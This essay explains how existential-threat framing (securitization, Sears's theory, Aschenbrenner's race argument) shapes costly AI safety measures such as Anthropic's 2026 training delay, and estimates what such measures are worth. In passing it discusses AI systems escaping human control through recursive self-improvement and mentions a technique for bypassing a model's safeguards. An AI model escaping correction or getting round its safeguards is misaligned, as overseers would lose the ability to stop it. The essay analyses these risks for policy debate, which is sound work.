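# Existential-threat framing and costly safety measures in AI development

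## What existential-threat framing and costly safety measures are

Existential-threat framing means presenting an issue as a danger to the survival of something valued, such as a nation or humanity. Governments have long described war this way, and company heads, researchers and officials now describe artificial intelligence (AI) this way. People disagree about how this framing affects decisions. It may lead developers and governments to accept costly safety measures, but it may also lead them to race harder to develop AI. Costly safety measures are steps that lower risk but require the actor to give up something it wants, such as time, money, capability or a lead over rivals.

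Both responses appeared in the autumn of 2026. In November Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, delayed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety reasons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the delay in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that developers had reached a dangerous period and needed to slow down, and in the same paragraph that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". In September President Donald Trump had rejected an earlier appeal from Amodei. The reason he gave for keeping ahead of China was that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

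Trump's sentence is about winning and doesn't mention survival. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, came closer to the language of survival when he said that losing the American edge would be a national security threat, according to NDTV's *Trump Rejects Calls To Slow AI Development Amid Race With China*. Trump also didn't oppose every safeguard. Later that month, he and the leaders of several large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside audits, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Still, a grave danger can be a reason to slow down or to speed up, depending on what the speaker thinks is in danger, and Amodei's paragraph contains both reasons.

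The warnings use a few technical terms. A frontier developer, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build more capable successors, which then do the same. In its full form, this process has no human involvement.

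Recursive self-improvement worries developers because it could lead to loss of control. The faster one generation of models builds the next, the less time people have to examine each one, and a flaw they miss in one model may carry over into its successor. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* adds that the methods for securing and monitoring models matter much more once models can build their own successors. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that recursive self-improvement had already begun across the industry by September 2026.

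### How an issue becomes a matter of survival

The standard account of existential-threat framing comes from international relations, where it is called securitization. *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde, 1998) describes securitization as the process by which an audience comes to accept that an issue threatens survival and justifies exceptional measures. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) lists its parts: a speaker who makes the claim, a threat, a referent object (the thing whose survival the speaker says is in danger), an audience that accepts or rejects the claim, and an exceptional measure that goes beyond ordinary politics.

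Suppose a town lies below an old dam. In a normal year, the council weighs the dam's repair against other spending, such as a new school roof. Then the mayor tells the council that the dam will fail this winter and that the town will not survive. She asks for the power to evacuate the lower streets and to hire a repair firm without the usual tender. The mayor is the speaker, the dam's failure is the threat, and the town is the referent object. The audience is the council, whose votes she needs, and in practice also the families who would have to move out. The evacuation and the skipped tender are the exceptional measures.

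The mayor's statement is only what the theorists call a securitizing move until the council responds. If the council agrees with her, she has securitized the dam, and the town now has an emergency instead of a maintenance problem, even though the dam's physical condition hasn't changed. Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde regarded such a statement as an act in itself, and E-International Relations' *Securitisation Theory* repeats their comparison with making a bet or naming a ship.

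People can agree about a threat and still disagree about how to respond. In a later definition by Buzan and Wæver, quoted in Stritzel (2007), the shared belief in a threat is meant to "enable a call for urgent and exceptional measures". E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* points out that the 1998 model let the audience do little more than say yes or no. Later scholars gave it a larger role. E-International Relations' *Security as a Normative Issue* cites work on audiences that reject the threat or challenge the proposed response. For example, the council might believe the mayor about the dam but vote to lower the reservoir instead of evacuating the streets.

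People responded to Amodei's September appeal in all of these ways. The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* reports that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call for a slowdown, while Trump called the warnings a hoax. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, wrote that if companies found their own unreleased models frightening, they were free to slow down without anyone's permission. He rejected the request for coordinated rules without taking a position on whether the threat was real.

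Some security warnings stop short of declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied 25 American statements about AI from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and they distinguish threat-based language from risk-based language. Threat-based language describes direct harm, often from a named adversary, and is used to ask for exceptional measures such as secrecy or freedom from the usual limits. Speakers who use risk-based language describe conditions that could lead to harm and ask for precautions and safety margins. For example, an engineer might advise a town council to keep a reservoir two metres lower until its dam is repaired. Both differ from normal politics, in which the dam repairs would compete for funding with other projects, such as a school roof.

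Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found both ways of talking in government statements. Technical organisations leaned towards macrosecuritization, in which the thing to be protected is larger than a state and may be humanity itself. They conclude that risk-based governance produces more lasting and more cooperative responses. That may well be right, but a claim about effects on policy needs other evidence, because counting and interpreting words in 25 texts can only establish how people talk. Amodei's November essay is nearer the risk-based end. It uses urgent language about the moment, but mostly proposes ordinary regulatory measures such as risk assessments, licensed testers and waiting periods.

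### A framing and the truth of the claim

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells state explicitly that an issue is securitized when people are persuaded that it threatens survival, whether or not it really does. A mayor who speaks well could get the lower streets evacuated because of a dam that would have stood another century. An engineer could also find a serious crack but write a dull report that never gets onto the council's agenda, in which case the danger is real but nobody has framed it as a threat to survival.

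Whether a warning persuades people is poor evidence of whether the danger is real. Neither Trump's dismissal of AI risk nor the agreement of rival chief executives changes how likely loss of control is, though the executives' view deserves some weight because they have access to evidence that outsiders lack. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect the leading companies. If that were true, it would be a reason to check Amodei's claims more closely, but doing so would still require examining the models rather than his motives.

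### What a safety measure costs, and whom

A step counts as a costly safety measure only if it lowers risk and the actor gives something up. A public statement of concern usually involves no sacrifice, and a delay caused by late chip deliveries doesn't lower risk. An actor can also recover some of what it gives up, because a reputation for prudence is worth money. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day it announced its delay, WSOC-TV reported. Share prices move for many reasons, and the company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, but the rise is a reason not to treat every delay as pure sacrifice.

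**Delayed training** sets a developer back, and how much this matters depends on how close the competition is. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead over China, and nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival. The company and its shareholders bear most of the loss, and customers wait longer for a better model. People who think the national lead matters would say the delay also harms the country, which had no say in the decision.

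**Withheld release** comes later in the process, when the developer has already paid for training and gives up the income from the model. Anthropic finished its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 and kept it for internal safety testing. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* puts the likely cost to Anthropic at billions of dollars. Amodei had wanted to avoid setting off a race, but the race began anyway, so the company lost the income for at best a partial benefit. OpenAI made a similar choice in September 2026, when it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A developer that withholds a model from customers can still use it in-house, which is where recursive self-improvement takes place.

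**Moving staff and computing power to safety** means the developer gives up whatever those people and machines would otherwise have produced. Anthropic transferred dozens of technical employees, mainly from the teams that train and run its models, and was transferring more than a hundred others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company is also trying out a rule for models that raise the state of the art. For 14 days after training ends, staff may use such a model for safety and security research but not to make the next generation more capable. The developer bears almost all of the loss from these transfers, and outsiders have trouble judging its size because they cannot see the work that did not happen.

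**Security of model weights** means guarding the numbers that a model learns in training, since anyone who copies them can run the model. Anthropic now requires its staff to train and run the most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access. Researchers lose speed and convenience, and the company pays for the equipment. The measure has unusually broad appeal because a stolen model would help a rival state, so people who fear such a state want it as much as people who fear AI itself.

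**Access for outside evaluators** requires a developer to give up secrecy and some control over its reputation. Anthropic has promised evaluators a desk, a badge, company computers and permissions like those of its own risk staff. They may publish without its editorial control, though the company may remove sensitive information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) sets out these terms and rightly objects that being watched is different from slowing down. Access lowers risk indirectly, by letting someone else check whether the developer keeps its other promises. The blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have stopped short of full employee-like access because they have intellectual property to protect.

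**Legal limits** extend the burden of safety measures to companies that would never have volunteered. Amodei wants authorities to be able to block the training or release of models that fall short of safety standards. His proposals would also make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. Each developer loses some freedom to decide, but none falls behind a competitor under the same law, which is much of the attraction for a company that already wants to slow down. The limits don't bind developers outside the law's jurisdiction. They might also burden newer companies the most, which is Sacks's complaint.

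A government can also restrict a single company. According to *AI #173*, the White House used export controls in June 2026 to shut down two of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, citing a technique for bypassing Fable's safeguards. The shutdown hurt the company and its customers, who had not chosen it.

### Three tests of a decision

A costly measure can still be a bad decision. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, securitization usually works when people believe that survival is at stake, feel that time is short and are willing to set the normal rules aside. Each of these conditions can make a decision worse in a different way, and each has a corresponding test.

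The first test is whether the decision-makers estimated the threat well, which takes more than sincere fear. They should be able to say how likely the harm is, how bad it would be, how soon it could happen and what evidence they have, and they should revise the estimate when the evidence changes.

The second test is whether they compared alternatives. Urgency makes people favour whatever measure has already been proposed, so a fair comparison includes a milder step, a stronger one and doing nothing. In his September essay, Amodei usefully asked those who had called for a pause in 2023 what they would have done with the extra time. His own argument has a similar gap. He calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, and thezvi complains that he never says whether he would want one that bound every relevant country.

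The third test is whether anyone could correct or end the measure. A measure passes if it has an end date, a condition that ends it, or a body with the power to review it. Emergencies make the test harder to pass, because the rules people set aside in a hurry are often the ones that would have required them to review the measure later.

A small case from February 2025 does fairly well on all three. Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet when its safety staff warned that people might use the model to help make biological weapons. Competitors were rushing to release their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway. After almost a week, the team concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and the company released it, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025),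 which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The staff checked the threat and changed their estimate. The company's written policy already named fallback options for a dangerous model, such as deliberately weakening it or postponing its release, and the delay ended when the tests did. The reassuring result doesn't make the delay a mistake, since nobody could have known it beforehand.

The same tests apply to a decision to speed up. "Whoever wins AI wins" includes an estimate of how harmful second place would be, and that estimate needs evidence as much as any forecast of catastrophe does. Racing is also one option among several. Speeding up has particular difficulty with the third test, because people by definition cannot correct a loss of control. A lost lead may be hard to recover too, but Anthropic let OpenAI go first in 2022 and by some measures had the most capable public model in March 2024.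 It is much less certain that a country could catch up with a rival state in the same way.

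## Whose survival is at stake: humanity's or the nation's

One of Amodei's two reasons is about protecting humanity, and the other is about protecting the nation or its values. If AI itself endangers humanity, whoever builds it, a rival country faces the same danger and is a possible partner. This threat-from-AI frame favours mutual restraint, with enough openness for each side to check on the other. If a rival's lead endangers the nation or its values, the rival is the danger. This threat-from-rival frame favours speed, secrecy and keeping the rival behind, so sending safety research to the rival's engineers is close to treason, although it is sensible under the threat-from-AI frame.

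Suppose a second town lies below the mayor's dam, on the opposite bank. If she fears that the dam will fail, she will ask the other town to share the cost of the repair. If she fears that the other town will seize the sluice gates and flood hers, she will want her own people at the gates first, and she will be willing to delay any repair that puts the gates out of service, even if the crack in the dam is just as bad.

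Official American documents roughly fit this pattern. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells compared a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, with President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission's report mentioned China 696 times. Militarization accounted for 10.7% of the labels the researchers attached to its passages, and regulation for 3.3%. For Biden's order, the figures were 1.6% and 20.3%. A commission on national security would write about defence in any case, so the comparison can't show that the frame produced the remedy. Biden's order also doesn't fit a simple rule, because it too names national security as something to protect but mostly proposes regulation. The dangers it lists come from AI systems themselves, so what speakers fear seems to matter at least as much as what they want to protect.

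### Sears's theory of macrosecuritization failure

Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist who died in 2023, developed a theory of how the two frames compete. In *Existential Security*, Sears (2020) proposed a security policy centred on protecting humankind and warned that the national security frame could make threats to humanity worse. In his doctoral thesis, defended in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023), he examined why states so often fail to act on such threats.

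The process he describes begins when people with a reasonable claim to speak on an issue, such as a group of scientists, warn that it threatens humanity and that extraordinary action could still avert the danger. A government could accept or reject such a warning for its own country, but there is no world government to do so for humanity, so the decision falls to the great powers. Their leaders also hear a competing warning, that their own nation's survival is in danger and that it needs strength against its rivals. The great powers can agree on restraint if their leaders accept the warning about humanity. If the leaders accept the one about the nation instead, each power fears the others more than the shared danger and doesn't restrain itself.

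Sears thinks three conditions influence which warning prevails: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much domestic influence each view's advocates have, and what political leaders believe about the threats. Rhetoric is only part of his explanation, so scientists may warn persuasively of a threat to humanity and still lose because one great power is overtaking another.

He counts a case as macrosecuritization failure only if a credible speaker presented the issue as an existential threat to humanity and offered a way to survive it, and states then did too little to reduce or neutralise the danger. An issue that nobody raised in these terms doesn't count, however dangerous it was.

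Sears studied three cases in detail: international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI from 2014 onwards. He looked at seven others more briefly. Four of the ten count as at least partial successes: nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole and nuclear winter (the prospect that smoke from burning cities would chill the planet). The failures are control of atomic energy, the prohibition of nuclear weapons, global warming, the later campaign to declare a climate emergency, biodiversity loss and AI.

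Ten cases is a small sample, and scholars disagree about how to score them. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who knew Sears, doubts the verdict on biological weapons because the Soviet Union cheated and launched the largest such programme ever. In *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023) also suggests that limits on anti-ballistic missiles were an excellent example of great-power cooperation. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, are stricter than Sears and find that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Sears defended his thesis shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so his verdict on AI predates most of the public warnings from company heads.

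The direction of cause is harder to establish, because states that already distrust each other tend both to talk about national survival and to fail to reach agreements. The talk may then be a symptom of the rivalry and do little harm by itself. Sears's theory partly allows for this, since the distribution of power is one of his conditions, but the separate effect of framing is still hard to isolate. However, the powers reached the biological weapons agreement in the middle of the Cold War, so rivalry alone can't determine the outcome.

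*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) extends Sears's argument by considering timing. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, explains that leaders disagreed about whether the atomic bomb threatened humanity when it was new. By the time most people recognised the danger, states had organised themselves around the weapon and would have found it hard to give up. Nuclear weapons also seem to make major wars rarer, but far worse if they happen. A leader can therefore accept that a technology threatens humanity and keep it anyway, because the benefits arrive now and much of the risk falls on later generations. If AI turns out to be similar, convincing governments that it is dangerous would not be enough to make them give it up.

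### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, published his book-length essay *Situational Awareness* on 4 June 2024. Kannegieter (2024) questioned its assumption that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do complex knowledge work at least as well as people) could arrive as soon as 2027. The essay's argument about rivalry largely does not depend on that date.

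In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest humans, will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with a 20-to-30-year lead in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people. Superintelligent systems could compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so he thinks a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive, even against a nuclear-armed country. He also thinks China could compete by building data centres and power plants faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms.

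Aschenbrenner accepts that developers might lose control of superhuman systems. To prevent this, they may need to stop for six months at the most dangerous point, or move a large share of their computing power to safety research. He thinks a country can do this only if it is well ahead. With a two-month lead, it would keep racing for fear of the other side, but with a two-year lead, it could "cash in" some of its advantage to make its systems safer. By this argument, anyone who wants such safety measures should want the more careful country to have a long lead.

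He calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a government that fears AI will also understand what it could lose by falling a few months behind. Arms control worked in the 1980s, he argues, because both superpowers kept thousands of warheads, so neither could overwhelm the other by secretly building more. But if a few months' lead on superintelligence is decisive, a country that cheated could gain almost everything. He would therefore have the United States negotiate after it has effectively won the race. It would promise China noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

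In the final chapter, *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner calls this outlook "AGI Realism". Its tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that "we need to not screw it up". He describes the dangers as real but manageable and dismisses calls for an indefinite pause as "clearly not the way".

### Does the argument create the race?

Soon after the essay's release, a critic who applied Sears's theory to it accused Aschenbrenner of helping to bring about the race he forecast. The critic argued that if enough officials believe national survival depends on being first, they will race even if no serious competitor exists. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity" in the essay. Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly referred to AI's risk to humanity.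 These counts are good evidence of what Aschenbrenner emphasizes, but they don't show that he is wrong, since a person who had correctly identified China as the greater danger would write in much the same way.

The objections to Aschenbrenner's reasoning are stronger. He rules out a pause because he thinks America must lead, but he argues for an American lead by assuming that a pause won't work. He never examines a moratorium or a single international project in any detail.

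Aschenbrenner's claim that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power also weakens his argument, because a country facing that threat would have a strong reason to attack before its rival finished building the system. He acknowledges this incentive, writing that "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". The critic infers that both countries might prefer that neither builds it. Projects this large would be hard to hide, so each side might be able to monitor the other well enough to keep an agreement. Cheating, which worries Aschenbrenner, would still be a risk, and its size depends on how much a country could do in secret.

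The most serious difficulty is that a government will struggle to justify giving up six months of its lead after telling its citizens that the nation's survival depends on staying ahead. The critic points out that the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, continued after the German effort had failed. The national frame makes stopping look like surrender, but the safety benefit in Aschenbrenner's argument exists only if somebody stops.

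Readers objected to the critic's claim that the national frame was "definitionally" dangerous because it leads to what Sears calls macrosecuritization failure. One argued that nobody can prove facts about the world by definition. Sears's term already includes an inadequate response to the danger, so saying that a failure leaves people in danger adds nothing. The critic conceded that the wording was poor and restated the point as a causal claim that the national frame leads states to respond inadequately. The critic also allowed that states might act effectively even where macrosecuritization fails. After these concessions, the argument rests on Sears's ten cases, and it is uncertain how to score them.

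Another reader agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives, which weakened his case, but thought he was probably right about the best course anyway. Others asked what alternatives there were. If governments won't agree to a pause, national security officials may be the only people in Washington with both the influence and the inclination to act. The critic answered that ordinary regulation, including technical standards and model testing, was still possible, and that treating AI as a national emergency would endanger such regulation.

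One disagreement, over how long it would take to learn to control superhuman AI, has little to do with framing, and a theory of how politicians talk can't settle it. Aschenbrenner expects that researchers could solve the problem in months, given enough computing power and a safe lead. If he is right, a two-year lead is very valuable. But if the work takes decades, the lead will run out long before the problem is solved, and the country that won the race will have built something it can't control.

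*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a later check of his predictions, finds that his forecasts about computing and energy held up better than his political ones. He had expected the American government to tighten security around AI, but since 2024 it has loosened export controls. Selling better chips to a rival makes little sense for a government that believes its survival depends on staying ahead. The national frame may therefore influence policy less than either Aschenbrenner or his critic assumed, and commercial interests may often matter more.

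### Who speaks for humanity

Replacing the nation with humanity creates another problem, because humanity has no spokesman. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, a response to Sears, ask who would speak for it. They argue that treating humanity as one endangered population hides how unequally people contribute to extreme risks and suffer from them. Powerful states have also used violence in the name of humanity and civilisation. Whoever declares an emergency on everyone's behalf gets to choose the emergency measures, and the result could be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity".

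They also worry that emergency powers meant for direct threats could keep spreading if governments used them against risks too, since risks are everywhere. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they read as leading towards surveillance of the whole planet. Sears expressed similar doubts in a 2020 exchange that Belfield quotes, asking "who defines 'humanity' and for what ends?" and admitting that his own work had obscured differences between communities.

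This objection clearly applies to AI. Some of the people who warn that AI endangers humanity run the companies that build it, and rules that only the largest developers can afford to follow would leave those companies in charge. Sacks's complaint about Amodei is a less academic version of the same point. But Hobson and Corry warn about power without testing the warning on a particular policy. The objection is strongest against measures that give the speaker new authority, and much weaker against a developer that asks for limits that would bind its own models first.

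The objection still applies when Aschenbrenner speaks for the "free world" instead. He wants the United States to use its lead to "enforce safety norms on the rest of the world", and most people living under those norms would have no vote in American elections.

### Holding both frames at once

Some scholars think advocates for humanity need the national frame. Buzan and Wæver, whom Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite, argue that states and civilisations last longer as referent objects than humanity does. One likely reason is that they have a clear outsider to define themselves against. Lewis-Jones (2025), writing about nuclear weapons in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, argues that protecting humanity will succeed only if states see it as part of their own national security.

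Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells describe how this could work. A government that feared AI-assisted biological weapons could require developers to limit what their models can do in biology, and could tighten the screening of synthetic DNA orders. It would do this to protect its own citizens, but other countries would be safer too. Governments similarly abandoned their biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. If that is right, the convention, which Sears counts as a success, began with the national framing that he blames for the failures.

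The two frames fit together here because AI is the danger in both. They no longer fit when the national danger is a rival's lead, which is also part of Amodei's position. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he described powerful AI as a "rite of passage" for the species. Quartz summarised his thesis as saying that the prize is so attractive that nobody in the race can be trusted to slow it down. He also wanted democracies to arm themselves with AI in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He worried about tools such as mass surveillance and swarms of fully autonomous weapons. Unlike the plain threat-from-rival frame, his position treats a democratic government as a possible danger too.

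A person can consistently fear both AI and an authoritarian state that controls it, but some measures reduce one danger while increasing the other. For example, developing AI faster to stay ahead of such a state may increase the risk of losing control of the AI. Someone who holds both fears therefore has to decide how much extra risk of losing control to accept to stay ahead, and how much of the lead to give up to lower that risk. Otherwise, their position is compatible with almost any decision, and they can cite humanity's survival when slowing down and the nation's when speeding up.

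On the available estimates, the choice seems tight. Amodei estimates the American lead over China at six to twelve months at most, well short of Aschenbrenner's comfortable two years. The six-month stop that Aschenbrenner imagines would use up at least half of the lead Amodei describes, and possibly all of it. A six-week delay would fit within it easily. On these figures, a person who holds both views can consistently support short delays, but can support long ones only if the lead grows, China also slows down, or the danger from AI becomes so great that coming second is better.

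Export controls on chips are meant to widen the lead. Amodei lists them with transparency laws among the policies that safety advocates supported to keep options open, and says these policies are "not enough". The controls also give Chinese leaders a reason to see the United States as the danger, which on Sears's account makes an agreement on restraint harder to reach.

China might also slow down for its own reasons. A reader of *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review of Amodei's essay, asked whether evidence that would make China stop could still be found. Clear evidence that developers cannot control their own models would matter as much in Beijing as in Washington, and Chinese leaders could act on it without trusting Amodei or the United States. Anyone who believes that both humanity's survival and the nation's are at stake therefore has a strong reason to look for such evidence and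 share it with the rival, even if that means giving up some secrecy.

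## How much cost a risk of extinction justifies

Someone can accept that AI might end humanity and still not know how much a developer or government should give up to prevent it. Without a benchmark, nobody can tell whether a six-week delay is far too short or an overreaction. Economists have a benchmark for ordinary dangers, such as road accidents and air pollution, and several have tried to extend it to extinction.

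### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the total amount a group of people would pay to prevent one expected death among them. If 100,000 drivers would each pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies generally use $10 million when they write health, safety and environmental rules, as Gilson (2026) explains in an article for Stanford's business school.

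The same arithmetic applies to bigger risks. Removing a 1% risk of death is worth, per person, 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. If a thousand people live below the mayor's dam and there is a 1% chance that it will fail and kill them all, the expected loss is ten lives. A repair that removed the whole risk would be worth $100 million, and one that halved it would be worth $50 million.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, points out that a payment of $100,000 per person is more than a year's economic output per person in the United States, about $85,000. But the payment protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of annual output per person.

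Extending the method from car safety to human extinction is questionable. People's willingness to pay doesn't rise in proportion to the risk, so the legal scholar Richard Posner used a value of only $50,000 per life for the tiny chance that a particle accelerator would destroy the planet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) rejects this discount on the ground that a life is worth the same however unlikely its loss. Lashkari, in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, asks whether human extinction is the same as the death of every individual. Anyone who cares about future generations will say extinction is worse, which makes the $100,000 figure too low.

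### Jones's model

Jones, an economist at Stanford, began with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. The United States reduced activity in response and lost about 4% of its gross domestic product (GDP). Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount, but the response shows that people will bear a large cost to avoid a risk smaller than many experts' estimates of the risk from AI.

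In his model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. The danger comes once, at the end of a period that lasts ten years in the main case. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar of consumption given up is worth exactly as much as the extra chance of survival it buys. Jones rearranges this condition into a short formula:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

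Here s is the share of income spent on safety, δ is the risk of extinction, and v is the value of a person's remaining life divided by average annual consumption. Average consumption is about $56,000 a year, so valuing a life at $10 million makes v about 180. The effectiveness of spending, η, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With a cautious η of 0.01 and a 1% risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, which means spending about 1.8% of income.

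For a fuller answer, Jones has to assume how the risk responds to money. In his main case, the risk starts at 1%, and no amount of spending can remove more than half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He varies the assumptions one at a time:

| Case | Best spending (% of GDP a year) | Risk left (%) |
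|---|---|---|
| Main case: 1% risk | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5 | 0.57 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly drawn values, including a risk between 0% and 2%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of the runs. When he let the risk range up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the share of runs with zero optimal spending fell to 13%.

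The percentages in the table are probably too high, because they are inconsistent with the value of life Jones assumes. In the main case, each person gives up 15.8% of $56,000 a year, or nearly $90,000 over ten years. In return, the risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare the cost of one year's spending with the benefit of ten years' spending. If it counted the cost in all ten years, the main case would justify no spending, and spending would be justified only if the initial risk exceeded about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best level would be about 8% of GDP a year. Jones's broad conclusion therefore holds for people who think the risk is 5% or more, but not for those who think it is 1%, unless they expect the spending to be more effective or give weight to future generations.

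### The risk a measure removes

A large risk doesn't justify a large sacrifice if the sacrifice barely reduces the risk. Lowering the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9% is worth $10,000 a person. Halving a 1% risk is worth $50,000 a person, even though that risk is a tenth as large.

Warnings about AI usually focus on the size of the danger, but anyone who proposes a costly measure also needs to show how it would lower the risk, and by how much. In Jones's model, the best amount to spend falls to zero if spending is a fifth as effective as in the main case, or if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. More effective spending can also lower the best amount, because less money is needed. In the table, the best amount falls from 15.8% to 12.5% when spending a year's GDP would eliminate 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%.

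Lashkari doubts that safety spending is separate from the pace of development. Most proposals for reducing the risk also change how developers build AI, or how fast. Their cost therefore includes any benefits AI would have provided in the meantime.

### The cost of waiting

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) gives the most detailed case that delaying superintelligence would do serious harm. He considers only the interests of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Superintelligence might cure most of what kills them, so he compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that is fatal if untreated.

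His simplest model adds up expected years of life. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it immediately would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that a planner acting for society as a whole would accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it were below 0.28%. This limit differs from the 97% figure because of assumptions about what success would bring and how to value it. Both figures describe how much danger is tolerable, not how dangerous AI is. Adding up expected years of life lets a small chance of an enormous lifespan outweigh a large chance of dying soon, but most people don't choose that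 way. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, and his later models allow for this.

He then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps lowering the risk. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give these answers for the simplest version:

- With a 5% risk that falls by a tenth each year, launch at once.
- With a 5% risk that falls by half each year, wait about seven months.
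- With a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, wait about eight months.
- With a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, wait more than nine years.

Very slow progress in reducing the risk favours an early launch because waiting achieves little, and very fast progress does because the risk soon becomes small. The longest waits occur at intermediate rates of progress. If people value near years of life more than distant ones, at a discount rate of 3% a year, the third wait grows from eight months to 2.6 years.

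The simplest model overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes that everyone has the same constant chance of dying, so if people have 40 years left on average, 2.5% of them die each year. The actual rate is only about 0.75% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day among 8.3 billion people, because most people are not yet old. Counting lives, a one-year delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points, and a six-week delay if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.1 points. These thresholds assume that AI would otherwise have stopped almost all deaths immediately. If it would have prevented one death in ten, the thresholds would be a tenth as large.

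In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent. Bostrom told a reader that he would endorse the paper's focus on existing people only as one part of a more complicated view, not as the correct view overall. In many of the settings it considers, the paper favours reaching advanced capability quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

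In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) measures the harm from delay by the services customers lose rather than by lives lost. In his model, a developer divides its computing power between serving customers, making models more capable, and safety research. Gan takes his inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which 18 months at full speed carries a 75% chance of permanently losing control of AI. He requires that the risk not exceed roughly 1% a month and that no new capability arrive more than a year late, so that a rival can't overtake the developer.

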